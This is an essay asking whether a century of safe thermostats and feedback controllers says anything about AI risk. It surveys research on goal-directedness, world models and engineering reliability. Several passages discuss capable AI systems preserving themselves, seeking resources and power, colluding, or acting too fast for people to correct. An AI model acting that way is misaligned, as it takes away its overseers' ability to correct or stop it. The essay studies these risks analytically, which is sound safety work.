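The paper tests this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favours a device over an agent by more than a hundred million to one. When the triangle heads straight for the magenta balloon, the calculation favours an agent by about 900 to 1. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away is still classed as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules.

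A thermostat's rule and goal are about equally simple to state, and both predict the same switching while the heater works normally. The probability that the thermostat is an agent therefore stays near one half however long anyone watches. The rewired heater would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that knew about the change would stop calling for heat, but the thermostat continues, which is evidence that it is a device.

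*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems for tests of this kind. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between on and off, every description of it is already short, so describing it by a goal can't be much shorter. The tests also use only a system's actual behaviour, and a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as it would if it were trying to stop the water.

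Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left in order to slide right. This change is evidence that it was choosing right to get the cheese. The rock in the pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

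The rewired heater is close to Kenton and colleagues' own thought experiment about thermostats. An existing thermostat does not adapt when the heater starts to cool the room, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is the most precise support for the objection, and it matches many people's feeling that a thermostat's purpose belongs to the people who made it.

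Anyone who uses this definition to dismiss the record of thermostats also has to accept that many trained AI systems have no goals. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but in general not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts after training. A trained system that detects halfway through a task that its commands have the wrong effect, and compensates, looks much more like the mouse. But control engineers have also designed adaptive controllers that can determine whether their commands push a quantity up or down. Such a controller would cope with the rewired heater, and it is hardly more alarming than an ordinary thermostat.

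*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the definition on more technical grounds. Someone must label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and the definition gives only a yes or no answer.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The prediction allows for any level of competence and otherwise assumes the system acts as randomly as possible. For example, a mouse that can go left or right might go toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the cheese is its goal has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores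 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Their opening examples do not include a score for a thermostat, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose a thermostat chooses between on and off once a minute, and always makes the choice that better keeps the room near its setpoint. It scores 0.69 each minute, or nearly 1,000 in a day. The total is large because the measure adds up over decisions, so it reflects how much evidence there is, not how clever the system is. By this measure, the thermostat is about as goal-directed as anything can be with respect to temperature, but it scores zero with respect to anything it cannot affect.

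With the heater rewired, the thermostat makes the worst choice every minute, yet MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it the same high score as before, because a system that reliably does the opposite of what a goal requires is as predictable as one that reliably pursues it. They acknowledge this and suggest giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* uses Scheffler's missing goal-object to criticise this measure. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse searching hard for it from one wandering about. Similarly, if the furnace breaks, the thermostat's switching no longer affects the temperature, so its score falls to zero though nothing in the thermostat has changed. The paper also objects more broadly that it is unclear how finely to specify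 a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze will not show which.

The thermostat is therefore a toss-up, a non-agent, or highly goal-directed, depending on the test. The question is still meaningful, because each test measures a different property. Only the test in *Discovering Agents* requires the system to respond when its usual means stop working. That property bears most directly on danger, since a machine that works against people has to find a way around whatever they do to stop it.

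### Pseudo-agents

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the ambiguity of "goal" to challenge the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity. Grace distinguishes utility maximizers from what she calls pseudo-agents. A utility maximizer always does whatever best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. For many such rankings, almost any resource would help a little, so the system has a reason to seek control of everything. A pseudo-agent pushes toward some outcome in a range of circumstances but does not take every effective opportunity to bring it about.

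Perfect maximization would take more computation than any physical system can do, so Grace regards every real system, people included, as a pseudo-agent to some extent. She describes a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end. A thermostat with a better algorithm might come next, and then one that also controls the windows. A system much further along keeps a room at 68 °F by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building "a vast mining empire". It has the same target as the ordinary thermostat but pursues it more consistently and inventively.

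She thinks many useful systems could stay near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. A household robot might run on a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep the house tidy. Nothing in those rules would lead it to look for strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more consistent. Another system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, using business plans and forecasts, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

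A common reply is that competition will push AI toward maximization, because a system that works out its own strategy saves its owner the trouble. Grace agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it favours extreme maximizers. If maximizers tend to do things their owners did not want, their owners have a reason to prefer something tamer. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also doubts that systems would reliably make themselves more consistent. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If they tried to fix this by ranking oranges and pears equally, their preferences would still be circular.

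Grace's economic argument is plausible for harms that fall on the owner but weaker for harms to other people, and she accepts that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society. Since she wrote in August 2022, companies have put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. This is movement along her spectrum, but it does not show that buyers want anything near the mining empire.

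### Which sense of "goal" the worry about AI needs

Kenton and colleagues give two reasons why competent goal-directed AI might be dangerous. First, its behaviour can go badly wrong outside the conditions its designers anticipated. This can happen to anything with a goal in the 1943 sense, such as the rewired heater. Second, it may seek resources and try to preserve itself because doing so helps with almost any goal. Having a goal in the 1943 sense is not enough for this, since a system can reduce an error signal without being able to discover that resources would help. The fear that AI will work against people therefore depends on a stronger sense of "goal" than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had in mind.

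How much this objection weakens the argument from controllers depends on how much the two senses of "goal" differ. If they were the same, the argument would stand. If they differ in kind, its first premise is false in the relevant sense, and the safety of thermostats is no evidence about systems that have goals in that sense. If Dennett and Grace are right that the senses differ in degree, the controllers' safety record covers only systems at the low end of the scale.

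Moderate doubt about whether controllers have goals in the relevant sense removes most of the evidential weight of a century of safe thermostats. The earlier calculation, in which the safe record lowered the probability that goals are enough for danger from one third to about 0.5%, assumed that controllers certainly have goals. If the probability that they have goals is only one half, then the chance of a safe record, even if goals were enough for danger, is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.48, because controllers without goals would have been safe anyway. The probability that goals are enough for danger then falls only to about 20%. With 90% confidence that controllers have goals in the relevant sense, it falls to about 5%.

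The objector is right about that, but the point may not help him as much as he hoped. If a goal in the relevant sense requires felt desire, the car on the road is a counterexample, since it can kill the man without feeling anything. If it requires a system to notice when its actions stop working, look for other means and compare them, then saying that a thermostat has no real goal amounts to saying that it lacks these abilities. Someone who accepts that a thermostat has a goal, and blames general competence for the danger of AI, would point to much the same abilities. The two would still disagree about how to describe a thermostat, but they would watch for the same things in an AI system.

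## The view that breadth of goals and general competence make the difference

Someone who accepts that thermostats have goals can still explain their safe record by how narrow they are. A thermostat's goal covers very little of the world, and the thermostat has hardly any ways to pursue it. On this view, an AI system becomes dangerous when it has both a broad goal and general competence. The first condition concerns goals and the second abilities, but people often treat them as one, perhaps because they usually give more capable machines more to do. Either can occur without the other, as with a child who wants peace on earth but has no idea how to bring it about, or a very resourceful thief who wants only one painting.

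### The breadth of a goal

A goal's breadth depends partly on how many variables it covers. A thermostat's goal covers one temperature reading. A self-driving car's goal covers its position and speed, the surrounding traffic, the rules of the road and the comfort of its passengers, and these often conflict. The goal of keeping a house's occupants healthy would be broader still, since their health depends on the air, the food, the water and much that happens outside the house. The more variables a goal covers, the more things can help or hinder it.

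A goal also has a time horizon, which is how far into the future results count. An ordinary thermostat acts on the present error. Integral action adds past errors, but the controller still takes no account of the future. If the goal were to keep a room within a degree of 20 °C for the next ten years, the target temperature would be the same, but the gas contract, the age of the boiler and the owner's plans to sell the house would all matter. A thermostat may also run for ten years, but it does so by repeatedly correcting the present error.

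Finally, it matters whether the goal can be fully met. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. After 180 days it has 720,000 unsold bottles. If the goal had been to keep 50,000 bottles in stock, production would have slowed to 6,000 a day once the warehouse held that many. A simple controller could pursue either goal, but only the stock target would lead it to slow production.

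### The parts of general competence

The most obvious part of competence is the range of tasks a system can do. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel call this range generality and grade it from 0 to 5. A system at grade 1 has mastered one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. At grade 2 it handles a family of similar tasks, and at grade 3 it works in several domains that require different mental abilities. Grade 4 covers most of the cognitive work that people do, and grade 5 covers all of it. A general system can also handle tasks it wasn't prepared for, so generality is not quite the same as a long list of trained tasks. To show how abilities can fail to transfer, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite the example of an agent trained to stitch wounds, which is work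 on the scale of centimetres, that will fail at planning a city.

Competence also depends on the means available, which Bengio and colleagues call affordances. They observe that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent that person may be. Such a person could still be called competent and merely lacking the opportunity to act, but it makes sense to count both skill and means when judging danger, since what a system can bring about depends on both. Counting a machine's outputs is a poor way to measure its means. A heater and a program that can only send text to its operators each have a single output, but the text may persuade the operators to act, and they can do almost anything.

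A system with a world model can compare actions before taking any. Lassiter and Bent describe an old division in AI between deliberative agents, which reason with an internal model of their surroundings, and reactive agents, which follow rules of the form "in this condition, do this". Hybrid agents combine the two. A thermostat is a reactive agent. According to the work Lassiter and Bent survey, a purely reactive agent can act only in situations that its designers thought through in advance.

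### A stuck sensor

Suppose that the sensor in the heated room sticks at 0 °C. The setpoint is still 20 °C, so the controller computes an error of 20 degrees and calls for 1,800 × 20 = 36,000 watts. The heater can deliver only 8,000, so it runs flat out. The room warms, the reading does not change, and the heater stays on until the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. With the outside air at 0 °C and a loss of 200 watts per degree, this happens when

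200 × T = 8,000

and the room stops at 40 °C. More generally,

highest temperature = outside temperature + heater power ÷ heat loss per degree.

The setpoint does not appear in this formula. The room would stop warming at 40 °C with the setpoint at 25 °C, and also if the controller's goal were to make the room as hot as possible. The harm is limited because the controller can act on the room in only one way and with limited strength, not because its goal is narrow.

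The goal of 20 °C also protects the room, because the heater eases off near that temperature, but only while the sensor works. A controller built for maximum warmth would heat the room to 40 °C even with a perfect sensor. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at a reading below 20 °C, heating no longer reduces the measured error, and the thermostat behaves just like the controller built for maximum warmth. A goal that can be satisfied is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it works only if the system can detect when the goal has been met.

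A controller that can act in only one way can cause only one kind of harm, but that harm may still be serious. A room at 40 °C can kill an infant or a frail old person. On a day when it is 30 °C outside, the same fault would drive the room toward 70 °C. A single valve in a chemical plant can do far more damage than any household heater.

Giving this controller more means would make the failure worse, while a better world model could prevent it. If it could also switch on two more heaters of the same size, it would have 24 kilowatts, and the room would heat up towards 120 °C. But suppose it had a model in which warming the room and its furniture by one degree takes 2 million joules. Starting from 18 °C, an hour at full power with the original heater should then raise the temperature by six or seven degrees. A controller with this information could infer that a reading stuck at 0 °C must be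 wrong, and shut the heater off. General competence brings both more means and a better model, however, and a good model is just as useful for finding further ways to heat a room, as in Grace's fantasy of the system that builds a mining empire to keep a house at 68 °F.

### Wiener on learning and speed

Wiener's bottle factory comes from an article in *Science*, in which he rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many inferred from this belief that people could always interfere with a machine, so they laughed off the writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had involved only power, whereas newer ones also involved some thinking and communication, so assumptions that had "seemed axiomatic a generation ago" did not carry over to them. This is an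 early form of the complaint that the record of older machines is a poor guide to AI, although Wiener himself had argued in 1943 that some of those older machines had purposes.

Wiener's main example was a program that plays checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chooses the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a winning trick can repeat it. A better kind stops playing from time to time to review its past games and calculate which weights would have correlated best with winning, so old tricks may stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame, where it kept using its middle-game strategy.

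Wiener contrasted rigid policies with machines "where the policy itself improves with learning", which he wrote that engineers were only beginning to build. An ordinary thermostat has a rigid policy, because it responds to its thousandth cold night exactly as it did to its first. If Wiener was right that learning is what matters, a century of such devices provides very little evidence about machines that learn.

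Learning did not make the checkers program dangerous, however. It could only move pieces on a board, and its goal was to win the game. In Wiener's more frightening example, a machine that learns in nearly the same way has far more powerful means, because it controls weapons. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

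Wiener's other concern was speed. Human control of a machine is a feedback loop in which someone has to see what the machine is doing, understand it and act. Wiener compared an operator who is too slow to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, an off switch may work, but the operator may realize too late that it is needed. People in the heated room have time to notice the fault because, with the figures above, the faulty heater takes a little over two hours to bring the room from 18 °C to 30 °C.

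Wiener's two concerns, speed and learning, are much stronger together than apart. A governor corrects the speed of an engine faster than anyone could by hand, but nobody has to keep up with it, because engineers know in advance how it will respond. A machine's speed becomes a problem when people cannot predict what it will do, and learning makes prediction harder.

Norbert Wiener's warning about "the purpose put into the machine" concerned machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people cannot interfere once it has started. A wrong purpose is dangerous when nobody can correct it in time, and a machine's speed and ability to learn reduce the time available.

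### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Among recent writers, Aguirre (2025) comes closest to Wiener in blaming unpredictability. In *Keep the Future Human*, he warns against combining autonomy (acting without much outside direction), generality (broad scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A chess program has plenty of intelligence in this sense but no generality. Early chat assistants were fairly general but left most actions to their users.

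A strong chess program makes moves that no human opponent can predict, since anyone who could predict them could beat it, but nobody expects it to do anything except play chess. Aguirre writes that the results of narrow AI may be unpredictable, but its scope and behaviour are predictable. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. GPT-4's developers trained it mainly to predict text, and it acquired many abilities they did not intend or foresee.

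This view explains the safety of controllers rather well. The engineer who installed the heater does not know what the room temperature will be next Tuesday, but she knows that the controller can do only one thing, so she can work out the worst case, as in the calculation above. If a system finds its own means, nobody can list everything it might do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on four dimensions instead of three: generality, autonomy, efficacy, and goal complexity. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. An agent at the lowest grade of goal complexity above zero can pursue a single goal fairly directly. Agents at higher grades can follow longer sequences of action, break a goal into subgoals, and balance many subgoals against each other. Agents at the top grade can interpret vague instructions and set goals of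 their own without limit.

These grades measure skill at planning, not breadth of goals, so a highly capable system keeps its high grade even when someone asks it to do something as narrow as switching off a light. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from how long a person would need for the same task.

They also profile four systems, including two language models that are now well out of date. The last row of the table below applies their definitions to a thermostat, which they do not grade.

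| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Household thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A thermostat gets the same efficacy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks odd, because a small effect on the physical world is graded the same as a moderate effect that works through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as rough guides that need refinement.

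Comparing the car with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more useful. The car equals or exceeds the language model on every dimension except generality. It can kill people, but few would expect it to scheme against its owner. If that intuition is right, the fear that a machine will work against people comes mostly from its generality, not from its autonomy or its power over the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a milder conclusion about generality, and it concerns a different risk. They think highly specialised agents can cause serious trouble in their own field but are unlikely to cause it across many sectors at once.

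### Whether the goal still matters

Goals can still matter on this view. Bengio and colleagues argue that people risk losing control of an AI system only if it combines affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would remove most of the risk. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers weight errors about cats twice as heavily as errors about dogs.

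By this test a thermostat is goal-directed, since it treats 20 °C differently from 18 °C. It is safe, on this account, because it has almost no intelligence and very few affordances. To make advanced AI safe, Bengio and colleagues instead propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have great intelligence but no goals. It would estimate the probabilities of various answers to a question and have no preference about what happens next. They would also restrict its affordances, so that the failure of one safeguard would not be enough to cause a disaster.

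Aguirre does not list having a goal among his three properties, though he assumes that autonomous systems will have goals and calls the opposite view "absolute nonsense". This omission makes no practical difference for thermostats, but it matters for a system with enormous general knowledge that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues would invest heavily in building such a system, provided it stays free of goals. Aguirre prefers tools that combine limited general ability with narrow AI and guaranteed human control, and wants governments to cap the computing power used for anything stronger.

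Bengio and colleagues expect that giving a highly competent system a narrow goal would not make it safe, even if narrow goals kept thermostats safe. In their view, even innocuous-seeming goals can lead a capable agent to preserve itself and seek power. They advise narrowing the system's knowledge and actions instead. That still leaves a risk, because several narrow systems might collude, and together they could have a range of abilities that none has alone.

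So the part of the explanation about competence has much more support than the part about goals. Wiener, Aguirre, and Bengio and colleagues all give reasons why a machine with little competence would be safe even with a bad goal, and the stuck sensor is an example. None of them gives a reason to think that a narrow goal alone would keep a highly competent machine safe. Incidents with AI agents now provide some evidence on that question.

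Comparing these accounts takes some care because their terms vary in meaning. Lassiter and Bent find that "agent" still has no standard definition. In defining the term, OpenAI stresses doing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent's own framework has five dimensions, including learning and adaptation, which was central for Wiener, but it does not include generality.

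### Whether competence requires a world model

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If they were right, a good thermostat would contain a model of its room, so having a world model would not distinguish general AI from simple controllers.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) think in *General agents contain world models* that the proof establishes much less than the slogan. On their reading, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby then treat the policy as a model in which each action represents the state it responds to. But the policy may prescribe the same action in every state. A heater with no sensor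 would count as a model of a room if one fixed setting happened to keep the room steadiest.

The heated room supports Conant and Ashby slightly more than this criticism allows. With integral action, the controller's integral term settles at 4,000 watts, the rate at which the room loses heat at 20 °C. Anyone who knew the outside temperature could calculate from this how leaky the room is. The controller therefore contains accurate information about the room, but unlike a system with a world model, it cannot use that information to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

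Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger result. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as getting to the kitchen at some point and then immediately switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

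Their first theorem is that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can recover the probabilities of the environment. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose switching on a heater warms a room within five minutes with probability 0.8, and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.19 if the agent is competent at goals of depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001.

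The proof offers the agent a bet. The agent switches on the heater in a cold room 100 times and chooses between two goals, that the room warms up at most r times or that it warms up more than r times. A competent agent pursues the second goal when r is 30 and the first when r is 95. An ideal agent switches goals at r = 80, which reveals that the probability of the heater warming the room is about 0.8. Since this information can be recovered from the agent's choices without looking inside it, the agent must have learned it in some form.

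The second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all be reached immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model, and that its behaviour can reveal nothing about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. For example, an agent that wants a cold room to be warmer in five minutes only needs to know that heating works better than not heating, so it makes the same choice whether heating works 60% of the time or 90%.

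A thermostat is close to this second kind of agent. It can keep a room comfortable for years without a world model because it only ever has to choose the right action for the present moment. The two theorems thus connect one part of breadth, the time horizon, with one part of competence, having a world model. Any system that succeeds at a wide variety of long tasks must have a world model, even if nobody put one in deliberately. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from reacting directly to the world, with no internal representation of it.

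Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell at about the rate the formula predicts.

The result has limits that matter for judging danger. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which no agent in the real world can do. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also covers only the environment in question. An agent that can achieve any goal in a world of 20 states knows how those states behave, but that knowledge would not help it against a person outside that world. Industrial controllers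 that predict with a model of a distillation column are similarly limited.

Even a highly competent agent may also have little information about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, a depth of 101 and the same δ of 0.1, the formula allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. A system could perform long tasks in a house very well and still have no useful estimate of how often a temperature sensor sticks.

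## The view that engineering made controllers safe

A controller with a narrow goal and no general competence can still wreck the thing it controls. The governor on George Airy's telescope only had to keep it turning at one speed, but it became unstable. Control engineers have reason to argue that controllers became safe because people studied how they fail and then changed the designs, the tests and the rules, not because feedback is safe by nature. If that is right, similar work might make AI systems safe too.

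The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a version of this view. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to interfere, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they write that "we are good at building tightly scoped automated tools" while people keep control of the whole system.

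Many of the safeguards recommended for AI come from older kinds of engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker stops a system when a measurement crosses a threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. Redundancy provides spares for critical parts. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each person or program access only to what its task requires. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts least privilege first among the principles in its companion report on AI agents.

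Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in two other methods. They think training a model to refuse harmful requests is too brittle to be the main defence, because a model writing a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or for fraud. If a person has to approve every action, they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them. They also expect ordinary caution to eliminate bad systems early. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, people would redesign it long before trusting it with more.

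### From governors to stability margins

The oldest of the engineers' methods goes back to 1868, when Maxwell studied how governors respond to a small disturbance in an engine's speed. In his equations, the disturbance is a sum of terms that each change as eᵖᵗ, some of them while oscillating. A term with p = −1 per second shrinks to 37% of its size in a second, while one with p = +1 grows to 2.7 times its size. The governor is stable only if every p is negative or, for oscillating terms, has a negative real part. Engineers call these values poles. They can calculate them from masses, springs and friction before building the machine, and change the design if one comes out positive.

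Such a calculation depends on assumed values, and friction in a real machine is never quite what the designer assumed. So engineers also ask how wrong the numbers could be before the system became unstable. They look for the frequency at which corrections come exactly half a cycle late and so feed the swings. If a swing at that frequency produces a correction half its own size, the swings die out. The controller's response would have to double before they kept going, and this factor of two is called the gain margin.

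The phase margin is how much later a correction could come before it was half a cycle late, at the frequency where a swing produces a correction of its own size. Engineers measure it in degrees, with 360 to the cycle. Suppose that a swing at this frequency takes four hours in the room with the heated concrete floor. A phase margin of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle, would then allow another half hour of delay.

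The NASA engineer Jared Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of about two (6 decibels) as typical requirements for flight control. He also points out that using the two margins separately has a weakness, because an aircraft might tolerate either a doubled response or an extra eighth of a cycle of delay, but still become unstable with a little of each.

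### Limits and independent shutdown

Limiting the actuator protects against a stuck sensor in a way that a good stability margin does not. When the sensor in the heated room stuck at 0 °C, the 8-kilowatt heater drove the room to 40 °C. With a 5-kilowatt heater, the room would stop warming at 5,000 / 200 = 25 °C. But on a night at −10 °C, the smaller heater could not get the room above 15 °C.

A separate cut-out avoids most of that drawback. Suppose a second thermostat, with its own sensor and switch, cuts the power at 28 °C whatever the main controller does. If the main controller develops a dangerous fault once in ten years, and the cut-out fails to act one time in a thousand, the room overheats about once in 10,000 years. Reactors and chemical plants have protection systems of this kind, used only to shut the plant down. The estimate holds only if nothing disables both devices together,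 and the method works only if switching off is safe, as it usually is for a furnace but not for an aircraft in flight.

The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. It has four safety integrity levels, with separate scales for functions that act only occasionally, such as a cut-out, and for functions that run continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
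|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The cut-out in the example is on the border between levels 2 and 3. Higher levels also require stricter methods of design and checking because software, unlike a valve, does not wear out at a measurable rate.

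### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a similar target. According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. (They also give 10⁻⁵ as the requirement for level 4 of IEC 61508, but that is the far end of the band, and a function that acts occasionally qualifies once its chance of failure is below 10⁻⁴.)

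The aviation figure comes from rough arithmetic. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that a new aircraft might have a hundred different ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe and divided the 10⁻⁷ among them, so the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to each kind of failure separately.

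Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying. By the rule of dividing three by the number of trials, being 95% confident would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a thousand years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. In a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, the Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein said that even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, so the aircraft's designers have to build a very reliable system from much less reliable parts.

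Suppose a controller has two channels, each a complete set of sensors and computers that can do the job alone, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than the aviation target. But suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a lightning strike or a mistake in a program they share. These alone occur at a rate of

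0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

per hour. The controller is now a thousand times worse than the first estimate and misses the target by a factor of a hundred. A third identical channel would hardly help. It would cut the rate of independent triple failures to 10⁻¹⁵, but the failures with a shared cause would stay at 10⁻⁷. To reach 10⁻⁹, the designers would have to reduce the proportion of shared failures from 1% to 0.01%.

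It is also hard to tell which channel has failed. Stein (2003) explains in the published version of the lecture that a majority vote needs three channels to survive one failure and five to survive two. But each channel calculates a number from its own slightly different sensor readings, so the outputs of healthy channels differ a little, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure. Integral action makes this harder because each channel adds up its own sensor noise in a running total, and the totals drift apart without limit. A common solution is to make the channels exchange data and work from identical inputs, but then the equipment that connects them has to be extremely reliable as well.

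Identical computer channels share every design mistake. The Space Shuttle therefore carried a fifth channel that differed from the four main ones. On the Airbus A320, the channels used two brands of microprocessor, and separate teams wrote the software in different programming languages. These precautions are expensive, and they support the engineers' claim that much of the safety in modern flight control comes from deliberate work.

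Rabanser and colleagues have begun to apply the same standards to AI agents. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, recognises when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. They measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Giving full marks for constant failure makes sense because an engineer can plan around a part that always fails under known conditions. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. So far, AI developers have not repeated what the aircraft industry did, though this does not show that they can't.

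### What no design can remove

Better engineering helps with everything described so far. Control theory also sets limits that no controller can exceed. Hendrik Bode published the best known of these in 1945, while working on amplifiers.

Engineers describe how well feedback suppresses disturbances by a quantity called the sensitivity, S. If feedback halves the effect of a disturbance at some frequency, S is 0.5 there, and if it doubles the effect, S is 2. For an unstable plant under a stabilising controller, Bode's integral is

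∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

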